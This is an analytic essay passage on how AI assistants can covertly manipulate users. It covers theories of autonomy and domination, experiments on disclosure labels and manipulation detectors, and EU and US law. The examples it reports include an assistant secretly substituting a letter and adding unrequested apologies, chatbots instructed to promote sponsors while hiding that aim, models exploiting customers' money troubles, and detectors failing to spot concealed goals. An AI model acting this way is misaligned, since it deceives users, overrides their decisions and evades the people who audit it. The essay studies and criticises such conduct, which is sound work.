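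John Christman's theory of autonomy focuses on how a desire developed. In an early version, a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention. They must also be able to reflect without self-deception or anything else that inhibits their judgement. We could show the traveller the record of 24 commissions and see how they react. They might be furious with the company but still love the hotel, in which case the company has wronged them but the taste is probably their own. Or they might stop enjoying the hotel, as people sometimes stop enjoying a gift when they learn why it was given.

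Alfred Mele thinks such a test can be too easy to pass. In his best-known example, Ann is a philosopher who has chosen to devote her life to work. Her colleague Beth has other interests until brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. Beth approves of her new values as fully as Ann approves of hers, and she might be grateful if told what had happened. Mele argues that Beth's values are still not autonomous, because the brainwashing bypassed her capacity to control her own mental life and left her unable to shed them. Ann acquired the same values by exercising that capacity.

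Few assistants could do anything so drastic. The traveller's new taste depends on real breakfasts and real staff, and a fortnight at hotel A might reverse it. Mele's example therefore supports only a modest complaint about the hotels. It would support a much more serious complaint about an assistant that used someone's loneliness to make them care less about their friends, especially if they had no one left who might persuade them otherwise.

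Yang's experiment shows how little we can learn from approval after the event. Of the 45 people who sent the substituted letter, 34 then said that suspending the investment was what they intended. Some would have changed their minds anyway. Even when the assistant had written the cancellation letter as asked, 43% of people moved back to suspension, compared with 70% when it substituted the letter. The substitution seems to have produced agreement in about 16 of the 60 people who received it. We couldn't identify those 16 by asking them, because they would give the same answer as the people who would have changed their minds anyway.

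### Whether the wrong lies in hiding

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Secrecy is the problem because people who notice an attempt to influence them can treat it as one more fact to consider, but if they don't notice it, they may believe they are acting for their own reasons while carrying out another person's plan. This explains what is wrong with the traveller's 24 bookings even if the hotel is pleasant. The commission shaped the traveller's tastes without the traveller ever having the chance to take it into account.

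Michael Klenk objects that manipulation is only sometimes hidden. For example, a man may know that his mother is guilt-tripping him when she sighs that she will spend another Christmas alone, and still cancel his holiday. The companion apps' openly clingy replies to a goodbye also kept people talking. Hidden influence can also be harmless. An assistant that silently removes fraudulent websites from its search results influences its user's choices, but hardly anyone would call this manipulation.

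Klenk proposes instead that manipulators are careless: they choose a method because it works, without caring whether it helps the other person see good reasons for the choice. This fits trained assistants well. A model that learns to flatter because flattery earns approval has no plan to conceal anything, so it does not easily fit a theory that requires someone to exploit the user intentionally. But its training selected whatever worked, which is what Klenk means by carelessness. The definition may be too broad, however. It might count a nurse as manipulative for chatting about football to distract a patient during an injection, since the chat isn't meant to give the patient reasons.

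Hiding an influence is probably best understood as making other wrongs worse, because it prevents people from correcting for the influence, asking about it or going elsewhere. This also suggests why Susser and colleagues' view is so persuasive for long-term use. Users have to notice an influence, such as a guilt trip, before they can decide to ignore it the next time.

### An assistant that never has to intervene

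Now suppose an assistant has a hidden aim but never acts on it. This time the traveller loves hotel B from the start, for reasons unrelated to the assistant. The assistant has instructions to let them book B, but to say that A is full if they ever seem about to choose it. They never do, so after twenty trips the assistant has only carried out their wishes.

The example adapts one that Frankfurt published in 1969. A man called Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to intervene if Jones is about to decide otherwise, but Jones does it of his own accord. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible for the act even though he could not have avoided it. For the same reason, the bookings seem to be the traveller's own. Nobody influenced the traveller, so nobody manipulated them by Susser and colleagues' definition.

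Critics of Frankfurt's example ask how Black could know in advance what Jones will decide. If Black relies on a fallible sign, Jones may be able to decide otherwise. A booking assistant can avoid this problem by waiting until the traveller asks for A and then refusing to book it. But then the traveller is still free to decide on A, though they can't get it and so have fewer options than they think.

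If a decision lacks independence whenever it would change with the assistant's hidden aim, then whether this traveller's decision is independent depends on how we change the aim. If we remove the commission, the traveller still books B, so the aim has made no difference. If we move the commission to A, the assistant would presumably steer the traveller from B to A. The first comparison measures how much influence the assistant has exercised, and the second measures how much power it has. For most users the two go together, but the assistant has power over this traveller without having influenced the booking.

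They have also been lucky that the assistant never had to intervene. If there had been a 5% chance on each trip that they would choose A, the chance of twenty trips without an intervention would have been only 36% (0.95²⁰). And they are mistaken about something material, since they believe that the assistant would book whatever they asked for.

### Unused power as a loss of freedom

Philosophers in the republican tradition would say that this traveller overestimates their own freedom. Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree whenever someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their choices, whether or not that person uses it. He calls this domination. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but the slave can live as they please only because the master allows it.

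The argument also applies to honest assistants. A company that runs one could instruct it to favour a sponsor at any time, and users would have trouble telling. If unchecked power is enough for domination, the users are already dominated. Banks and electricity suppliers could also do us a great deal of harm, but on the republican view they do not dominate us as long as courts, regulators and competitors check their power. Whether an assistant dominates its users then depends less on how it has behaved than on who could detect misuse and stop it.

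Danaher worries less about the companies' power, because nobody has to use an assistant and it is easier to know whom to blame when a few well-known firms control most of them. Danaher also points out that the Church once had a more pervasive influence on ordinary Europeans than any technology company has now. But a republican would say that the Church dominated people too. The freedom to stop using an assistant is a better answer, but it weakens as people come to rely on the assistant's records and lose the skills they would need without it.

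Some critics of republicanism reply that the likelihood of interference matters, not its mere possibility. They argue that a slave whose master would certainly never interfere is as free to act as anyone else, although such certainty is rare. They seem right about the options a person has. But the traveller in the last example can also complain that they trusted the assistant to act for them when it was ready to act against them. The traveller could reasonably dismiss a human travel agent on learning of such an arrangement, even after twenty perfect trips.

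### Steering people for their own good

An assistant may secretly steer people even when it serves no sponsor. In Yang's first scenario, DeepSeek V4-Pro delivered 44 of the 45 letters, but 28 of them contained apologies, self-blame or conciliatory phrases that the executive hadn't requested. Many of these letters may have been kinder than the executive intended, and perhaps better received, but they put an apology in the executive's name that the executive had not decided to make.

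An assistant with kind intentions has no reason to exploit the user, but its secrecy is harder to justify. It would take the model one sentence to offer the executive a gentler letter, and if they would reject the offer, softening the letter secretly overrules them. A harder case is an assistant that lists low-stakes options first for a gambler who has often spoken of wanting to stop. The gambler might well approve on reflection, but could just as easily have approved beforehand if asked.

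Steering is a form of delegation when the user has asked for it beforehand. In a case Yang collected, a programmer who wanted to learn how a program worked told an assistant at the start of the project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. Dworkin makes a similar point with Odysseus, who told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang. The crew were carrying out his own decision when they restrained him.

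Danaher argues that someone who follows a recommendation without understanding it can still have intelligible reasons for trusting its source. Sharma and colleagues likewise don't count deference as disempowering in itself. Both seem right, but a user who defers to an assistant permits only what they had in mind when they agreed to it. A traveller who tells an assistant to choose all their hotels can't complain about not seeing the options, but they haven't agreed to let a hotel chain make the choice.

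### The comparison with upbringing

Parents, schools, religions and advertisers shape people long before they can object, and mostly without explaining themselves, so nobody chooses their first values. Danaher concludes that it is naive to treat assistants as a special threat simply because they are new. Anyone who thinks they are worse must identify something distinctive about where their influence comes from or how it works. Danaher takes two possibilities seriously, commercial motives and "hypernudging", Karen Yeung's term for steering that continually adjusts to the individual. But Danaher thinks hypernudging differs from ordinary nudging only in degree, and suggests that much of it is giving people what they have already shown they like.

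The 24 bookings are a problem for that last suggestion, since after enough of them an assistant that created a taste will appear to be satisfying it. The traveller also already had preferences about hotels, whereas a small child has few settled values for an upbringing to bypass and needs to acquire some to be able to choose at all. Children usually hear from people who disagree with one another, such as a strict father and an indulgent grandmother, which gives them some means of questioning each. Someone who takes most of their advice from one assistant may have no such variety.

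Some parents isolate their children and teach them never to question a doctrine, and we criticise those parents even when the children grow up content. So the comparison with upbringing shows that some unseen influence is unavoidable and some is good, but not that all of it is harmless. If a couple secretly accepted payments from a hotel chain to raise their daughter to love its hotels, she would have good reason to be appalled when she found out, even if she had enjoyed every stay.

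## Whether disclosure, detection and legal duties restore agency

The obvious remedy for hidden influence is to reveal it. If the hotel assistant had to mention its commission, the traveller would know whom it works for, and so would regain part of their understanding. But the disclosure would not bring back a hotel the assistant had removed, cancel a surcharge or supply a second opinion. It would restore the traveller's independence only to the extent that it helped them resist the steering. Several experiments have tested how well people use disclosures in this way.

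### Labels that identify an AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written the message, some saw one saying that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Most people believed the label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and the label made no significant difference. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery had a similar result.

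In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss one of 60 policies live with a chatbot that argued for it on behalf of a campaign. Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one, which almost everyone remembered afterwards. The label gave participants little new information, because at least 98% in every group knew they had been talking to an AI.

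Identity labels can still be useful despite these results. They matter more when people are mistaken about whom they are dealing with, as they were in Marchegiani's help chat and with the invented testimony on Reddit. Most users of an AI assistant already know they are dealing with an AI.

### Disclosing the aim

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the same label with quotations from the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method of persuading with facts and evidence, and the order to conceal its goal. Support rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. These participants also argued back more and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign. Campaigns therefore have good reason not to volunteer this information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

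The experiment cannot separate the effect of learning the chatbot's aim from that of learning that the chatbot had been told to hide it. It also measured how much people's opinions changed, not whether those opinions became better founded. Someone who discounts everything a persuasive chatbot says will resist its good arguments as well as its bad ones.

Disclosure did less for shoppers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book to keep from a catalogue of about 5,500. They picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so choosing at random would yield a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The last column gives the average share of the books people named as promoted that were actually promoted, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

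| What the shopper used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with an advance warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

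The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels together. This difference could be chance, because the margin of error includes both a reduction of about 12 points and no reduction. The two groups also took part in different weeks. More than half of the people who had the warning still chose a sponsored book.

One reason is that the label did not change the chatbot's behaviour. It still praised sponsored books, added caveats to the others or described them flatly, and sometimes presented sponsorship as a mark of quality. Salvi and colleagues found that disparaging the alternatives predicted sponsored choices better than praise did. A shopper can discount the praise for a labelled book and still have no better information about the others. Disclosure may have helped more in the policy experiment because participants could keep their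 original opinion, while the shoppers had to choose a book, though the two experiments differ in several other ways.

After choosing a book, shoppers could exchange it for a dollar. They kept it at similar rates in all five groups, so shoppers the chatbot had steered did not seem to value their choices less. Salvi and colleagues then told everyone about the promotion and let them decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups that had talked to a promoting chatbot, including the group that had seen labels throughout. The labels had apparently not included all the information that mattered to that group.

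### DISARM: warnings during the conversation

A more detailed kind of disclosure explains, during the conversation, how the assistant is trying to influence the user. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat interface that does this. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice in the middle of the screen warns that the chatbot could be manipulative, names the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social) and tags any earlier replies that used a manipulative tactic. A short tutorial follows, after which users decide how much to look at.

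Each manipulative reply carries a small tag. Readers can click it to see the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, such as flattery or an appeal to authority, and an explanation of how it may be influencing them and which hidden incentive it may serve. A summary styled like a nutrition label shows the share of replies that used a tactic, lists the tactics and incentives so far, and describes what a healthier assistant would have done. An early version kept a detailed panel always open beside the chat, but the twelve people who tried it found this overwhelming and mostly ignored the panel.

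The experiment had 488 participants in the United States, aged 18 to 83. More than half used AI almost daily. They rated their agreement with several statements from 0 to 100, then chose a topic from those they had rated lowest for belief and confidence. Each participant exchanged seven to ten messages with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful conclusion, such as taking high risks with their money. Of the participants, 238 used the chatbot with DISARM and 250 used it without.

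| | Without DISARM | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the harmful belief (0–100) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Rise in confidence (0–100) | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| Trust in the chatbot's good intentions (1–7) | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Rated the advice as biased (1–7) | 4.3 | 5.6 |

The shift in belief was 78% smaller with DISARM, a large effect for an interface that didn't tell people what to think or how to reply. Smith and colleagues also classified the 1,927 messages that DISARM users sent. Users simply carried on with the conversation in 40.5% of them, disputed the advice in 28.4%, and challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%. The 40.5% figure probably overstates how passive people were, because about three of each person's eight messages came before the first warning.

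However, DISARM displayed the chatbot's own plan rather than detecting anything. Before every reply, the chatbot had to write down which tactic and incentive it was about to use. No company with a hidden aim would supply such a plan. Smith and colleagues also tried to infer the tactics from the text, but two of them agreed only moderately when they labelled 100 replies by hand, and an AI classifier agreed with them barely more often than chance.

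The experiment also had no group with an honest chatbot, so we don't know whether the same warnings would put people off good advice. People who have read that a chatbot is manipulating them may be reluctant to admit that it changed their minds. The results are best read as showing how much a warning could achieve if it were always right.

### Detecting manipulation from the text

Outside an experiment, a warning system or an auditor would usually have only the conversation to work from. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what the conversation alone can reveal. In its opening example, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without other instructions, the model recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. When instructed to promote the voucher, it told the customer to take it because money was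 tight.

They repeated this procedure with 15 models and 540 invented situations, each time recording the model's own recommendation and then instructing it to promote the other option. Fourteen models promoted it, and twelve used the customer's distress or money worries to do so. The researchers then trained detectors on replies from nine open models given explicit sales instructions, and tested the detectors on other situations, instructions and models.

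The detectors were 79% accurate at identifying whether a sales pitch exploited something the customer had disclosed when given only the reply, and 83% accurate when also given the customer's message. General-purpose models without this training reached 62% at best, where guessing would score 50%. But these tests contained equal numbers of exploitative and ordinary pitches. Suppose that only 50 pitches in 1,000 are exploitative, and that the detector correctly classifies 83% of each kind. It would catch about 42 exploitative pitches and miss 8, but it would also flag about 162 ordinary ones, so four in five of its warnings would be wrong. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more exploitative pitches.

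The detectors also missed more exploitation when the customer was vulnerable. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because kind replies also mention the customer's troubles, so replies that comfort and replies that pressure use mostly the same words. The detectors performed even worse when the customer's type of vulnerability was absent from the training data.

Telling whether a pitch came from the company's instructions or from the model's own tendencies was even harder. When the model was instructed to hide its goal, the original detectors did little better than guessing, and two human readers correctly classified 56% and 66% of a sample of 50. Training the detectors on several styles of concealment improved them considerably, but a company could always use a style they hadn't been trained on.

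*Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) describes an earlier test with simulated users. The detectors almost never flagged an honest assistant but missed 73% of the malicious ones. When they scored manipulation from 0 to 10 instead of answering yes or no, they missed 20%.

An assistant can steer a booking without exploiting a customer's weakness or writing a suspicious sentence, simply by putting one hotel at the top of a list. Prevention looks more promising here. GPT-6.1-sol, one of the models Jiang and colleagues tested, promoted the company's goal in at most 2.1% of its replies, whatever the instructions. A model that declines to steer customers protects their independence without requiring them to notice anything, but a company that objects can choose another model.

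### A duty of loyalty

Under a disclosure rule, an assistant may work for someone else as long as the user knows. *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) proposes a stronger standard, modelled on the duty that doctors and lawyers owe their clients. Designers would have to put the user's interests first, remove clear conflicts of interest (such as recommendations that earn the company money) and make any remaining conflicts obvious to the user. Users would be able to inspect, and preferably adjust, the assistant's goals, for example by giving more weight to price or privacy.

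They doubt that disclosure alone would work, because companies tend to bury notices in terms nobody reads or show them so often that people dismiss them. Salvi and colleagues' results support this doubt. They too suggest requiring companies to keep recommendations separate from commercial goals, along with independent audits of the assistant's instructions.

A loyal assistant costs money, because a company that offers an assistant free has to earn income from it some other way. Aguirre and colleagues would tie a company's income to people's use of the assistant rather than to what it recommends, either by charging a subscription or by including it in the price of a phone. They admit that loyal assistants might then go mainly to people who can afford them. A traveller who loses 13.8 a trip to a biased list and takes four trips a year would also gain by paying up to 55 a year for an honest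 one, but is unlikely to pay to avoid a loss they can't see. Some conflicts of interest would remain too. A company that no longer needs commissions still profits from users who feel unable to leave, and a phone maker has reason to make its assistant favour its other products.

An assistant's loyalty to its user can also harm other people. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a user has promised the same evening to his wife, for their twentieth anniversary, and to a visiting secretary-general, so his assistant delays the secretary-general's plane. They reply that a loyal assistant should reflect its user's manners and concern for others, with firm limits for users who have neither.

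Sometimes an assistant legitimately serves two parties. An employer who supplies one for business travel may want it to keep to a budget, and loyalty to the traveller hardly requires the assistant to ignore that budget. But the traveller can reasonably demand that the budget be the real reason when the assistant rejects hotel A.

Courts would also struggle to define a user's best interests. Aguirre and colleagues suggest distinguishing clear disloyalty, such as taking a kickback for a poor recommendation, from merely serving the user imperfectly. This makes the duty much more practical, because a court need not decide how much the traveller should value quiet to see that the commission should not have influenced the choice.

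Of these remedies, a duty of loyalty would do the most for users' independence, because it would remove the assistant's hidden aim instead of leaving users to correct for it. It would do less for their authenticity and competence, because an assistant that tries to serve its user could still flatter them, or do so much for them that they lose the ability to check its work.

### Control over personal data

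In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, Schneier (2025) proposes keeping each user's personal data in a store that is separate from any assistant. Different AI systems could read from it and add to it with the user's permission. The user would decide who could see which parts, withdraw access at will and look up who had used the data. The store would have to prove to outsiders, such as a bank, that its data were accurate, withstand theft and tampering, and be simple enough for people without security training. Schneier works on such a system at a company called Inrupt, so he has a professional interest in the idea.

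The proposal would do most to expand users' options. Leaving an assistant is hard largely because users lose the records it has accumulated, and a user who owned those records could take them to a rival. Users could also correct outdated information about themselves or delete a planted note that they prefer a particular hotel chain.

Schneier goes further and argues that an assistant cannot easily manipulate people who can see and correct the data it is using. This seems too optimistic. The assistant could use a completely accurate file to sell the traveller hotel B, and the accuracy might even help it make the sale. In practice, some tasks probably need more computing power than a personal device has, as Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* points out, so the data may end up on the company's servers anyway.

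### The European Union's rules

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulation outright since 2 February 2025. According to *Prohibited practices*, by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the ban covers selling, supplying or using an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if those techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

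To meet the demanding threshold for distortion, a technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, according to the unofficial searchable text in Algolia's *AI Act*. An unintended effect is enough, so good intentions alone don't exempt a company. But the word "purposefully" makes it less clear how the ban applies to manipulative behaviour that a model learned in training.

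Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again with thresholds for distortion and harm. It may well cover the airline customer's money troubles, but someone distraught after a divorce might not fit any of its categories. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) object to protecting listed groups. They argue that a person can become vulnerable within months and that no list of groups can be complete. They want protection to depend on what is happening in the conversation, with group membership as one of several warning signs.

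Article 50, the Act's transparency provision, has applied since 2 August 2026. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, notes that the article covers systems whether or not the Act classes them as high-risk. Providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic images, sound, video and text as AI-made. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule.

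An amending law came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems and added bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

### The European ban and the two hotels

The German regulator says the bans are meant to prevent AI systems that "reduce individuals to mere tools for achieving certain ends". An assistant that uses a traveller to earn commissions fits that description, but most versions of the hotel assistant would not meet the conditions for a ban under Article 5(1)(a).

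| What the assistant does | Banned kind of technique? | Distorts an informed decision? | Significant harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely says that A is probably noisy | Yes, deceptive | Yes | Probably not |
| Lists B first because of the commission | Doubtful | Perhaps, for travellers who stop early | Probably not |
| Mentions only B's real advantages | Doubtful | Perhaps | Probably not |
| Openly adds a fee to A | No | No, the traveller knows the facts | Probably not |
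| Books B until the traveller comes to prefer it | Doubtful | Hard to show for any one trip | Hard to show |
| Is ready to lie about A but never needs to | No | No | No |

The Act's ban probably doesn't cover even the outright lie, because a somewhat worse hotel is not a significant harm. The Act also covers harm to a group, so a regulator might try adding up the losses of a hundred thousand travellers, but many trivial losses may not add up to a significant harm. The ban would apply more clearly to an assistant that lied to someone in debt to sell them a ruinous loan.

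One reason for a high harm threshold is that breaches of Article 5 carry the Act's heaviest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Another is that a looser ban could catch a good deal of ordinary advertising. But the threshold means that the law protects people's autonomy only when losing it also causes them some other harm, so someone whom an assistant deceives into booking an equally good hotel has no claim under it.

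Article 50 does not help the traveller, who already knows that the assistant is an AI, because it does not require the assistant to disclose a commission. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a European consumer law, is more useful because it prohibits search results that conceal payment for a higher ranking. This would cover the list with B at the top if the commission counts as such a payment.

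### Rules in the United States

In the United States, protection comes mainly from general consumer law and from the states. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive commercial practices. The Commission considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, which is close to Marchegiani's materiality test. Aguirre and colleagues suggested using such laws against assistants that appear to serve their users while secretly serving others. This approach suits the hotel example better than the European ban does, because no one would have to prove significant harm. The lie about noise would plausibly count as deceptive, and the hidden commission might too.

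State laws on chatbots focus on whether people know they are talking to a bot. California's bot law, in force since 2019, prohibits misleading people into thinking a bot is human in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. A company that discloses the bot is not liable under this law, whatever the bot then recommends.

California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that the companion is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know are minors every three hours to take a break. New York has required similar reminders that a companion is not human since November 2025. Neither state's reminders would do much about an app that uses a hint to keep people talking when they say goodbye, because those people already know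 they are talking to a program.

California's privacy law comes closest to protecting autonomy explicitly. It defines a "dark pattern" as an interface that substantially impairs a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice, and agreement obtained through one does not count as consent. Because the rule concerns personal data, it could apply to an assistant that wears the traveller down until they share their contacts, but not if the assistant uses the same tactic to get them to book hotel B.

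Enforcing any of these laws against a hidden aim requires evidence of the aim. A traveller who complains usually has only the conversation, and Jiang and colleagues found that concealed goals were hard to trace from conversations, both for their detectors and for human readers. They suggest that platforms make companies register the commercial goals they give their assistants. An investigator could then look up the commission instead of inferring it from the wording of a hotel recommendation, and could penalise a company for an unregistered goal without proving that any traveller had lost out. A register would not include aims that nobody wrote down, such as a habit of flattery that a model learned from its users' approval.
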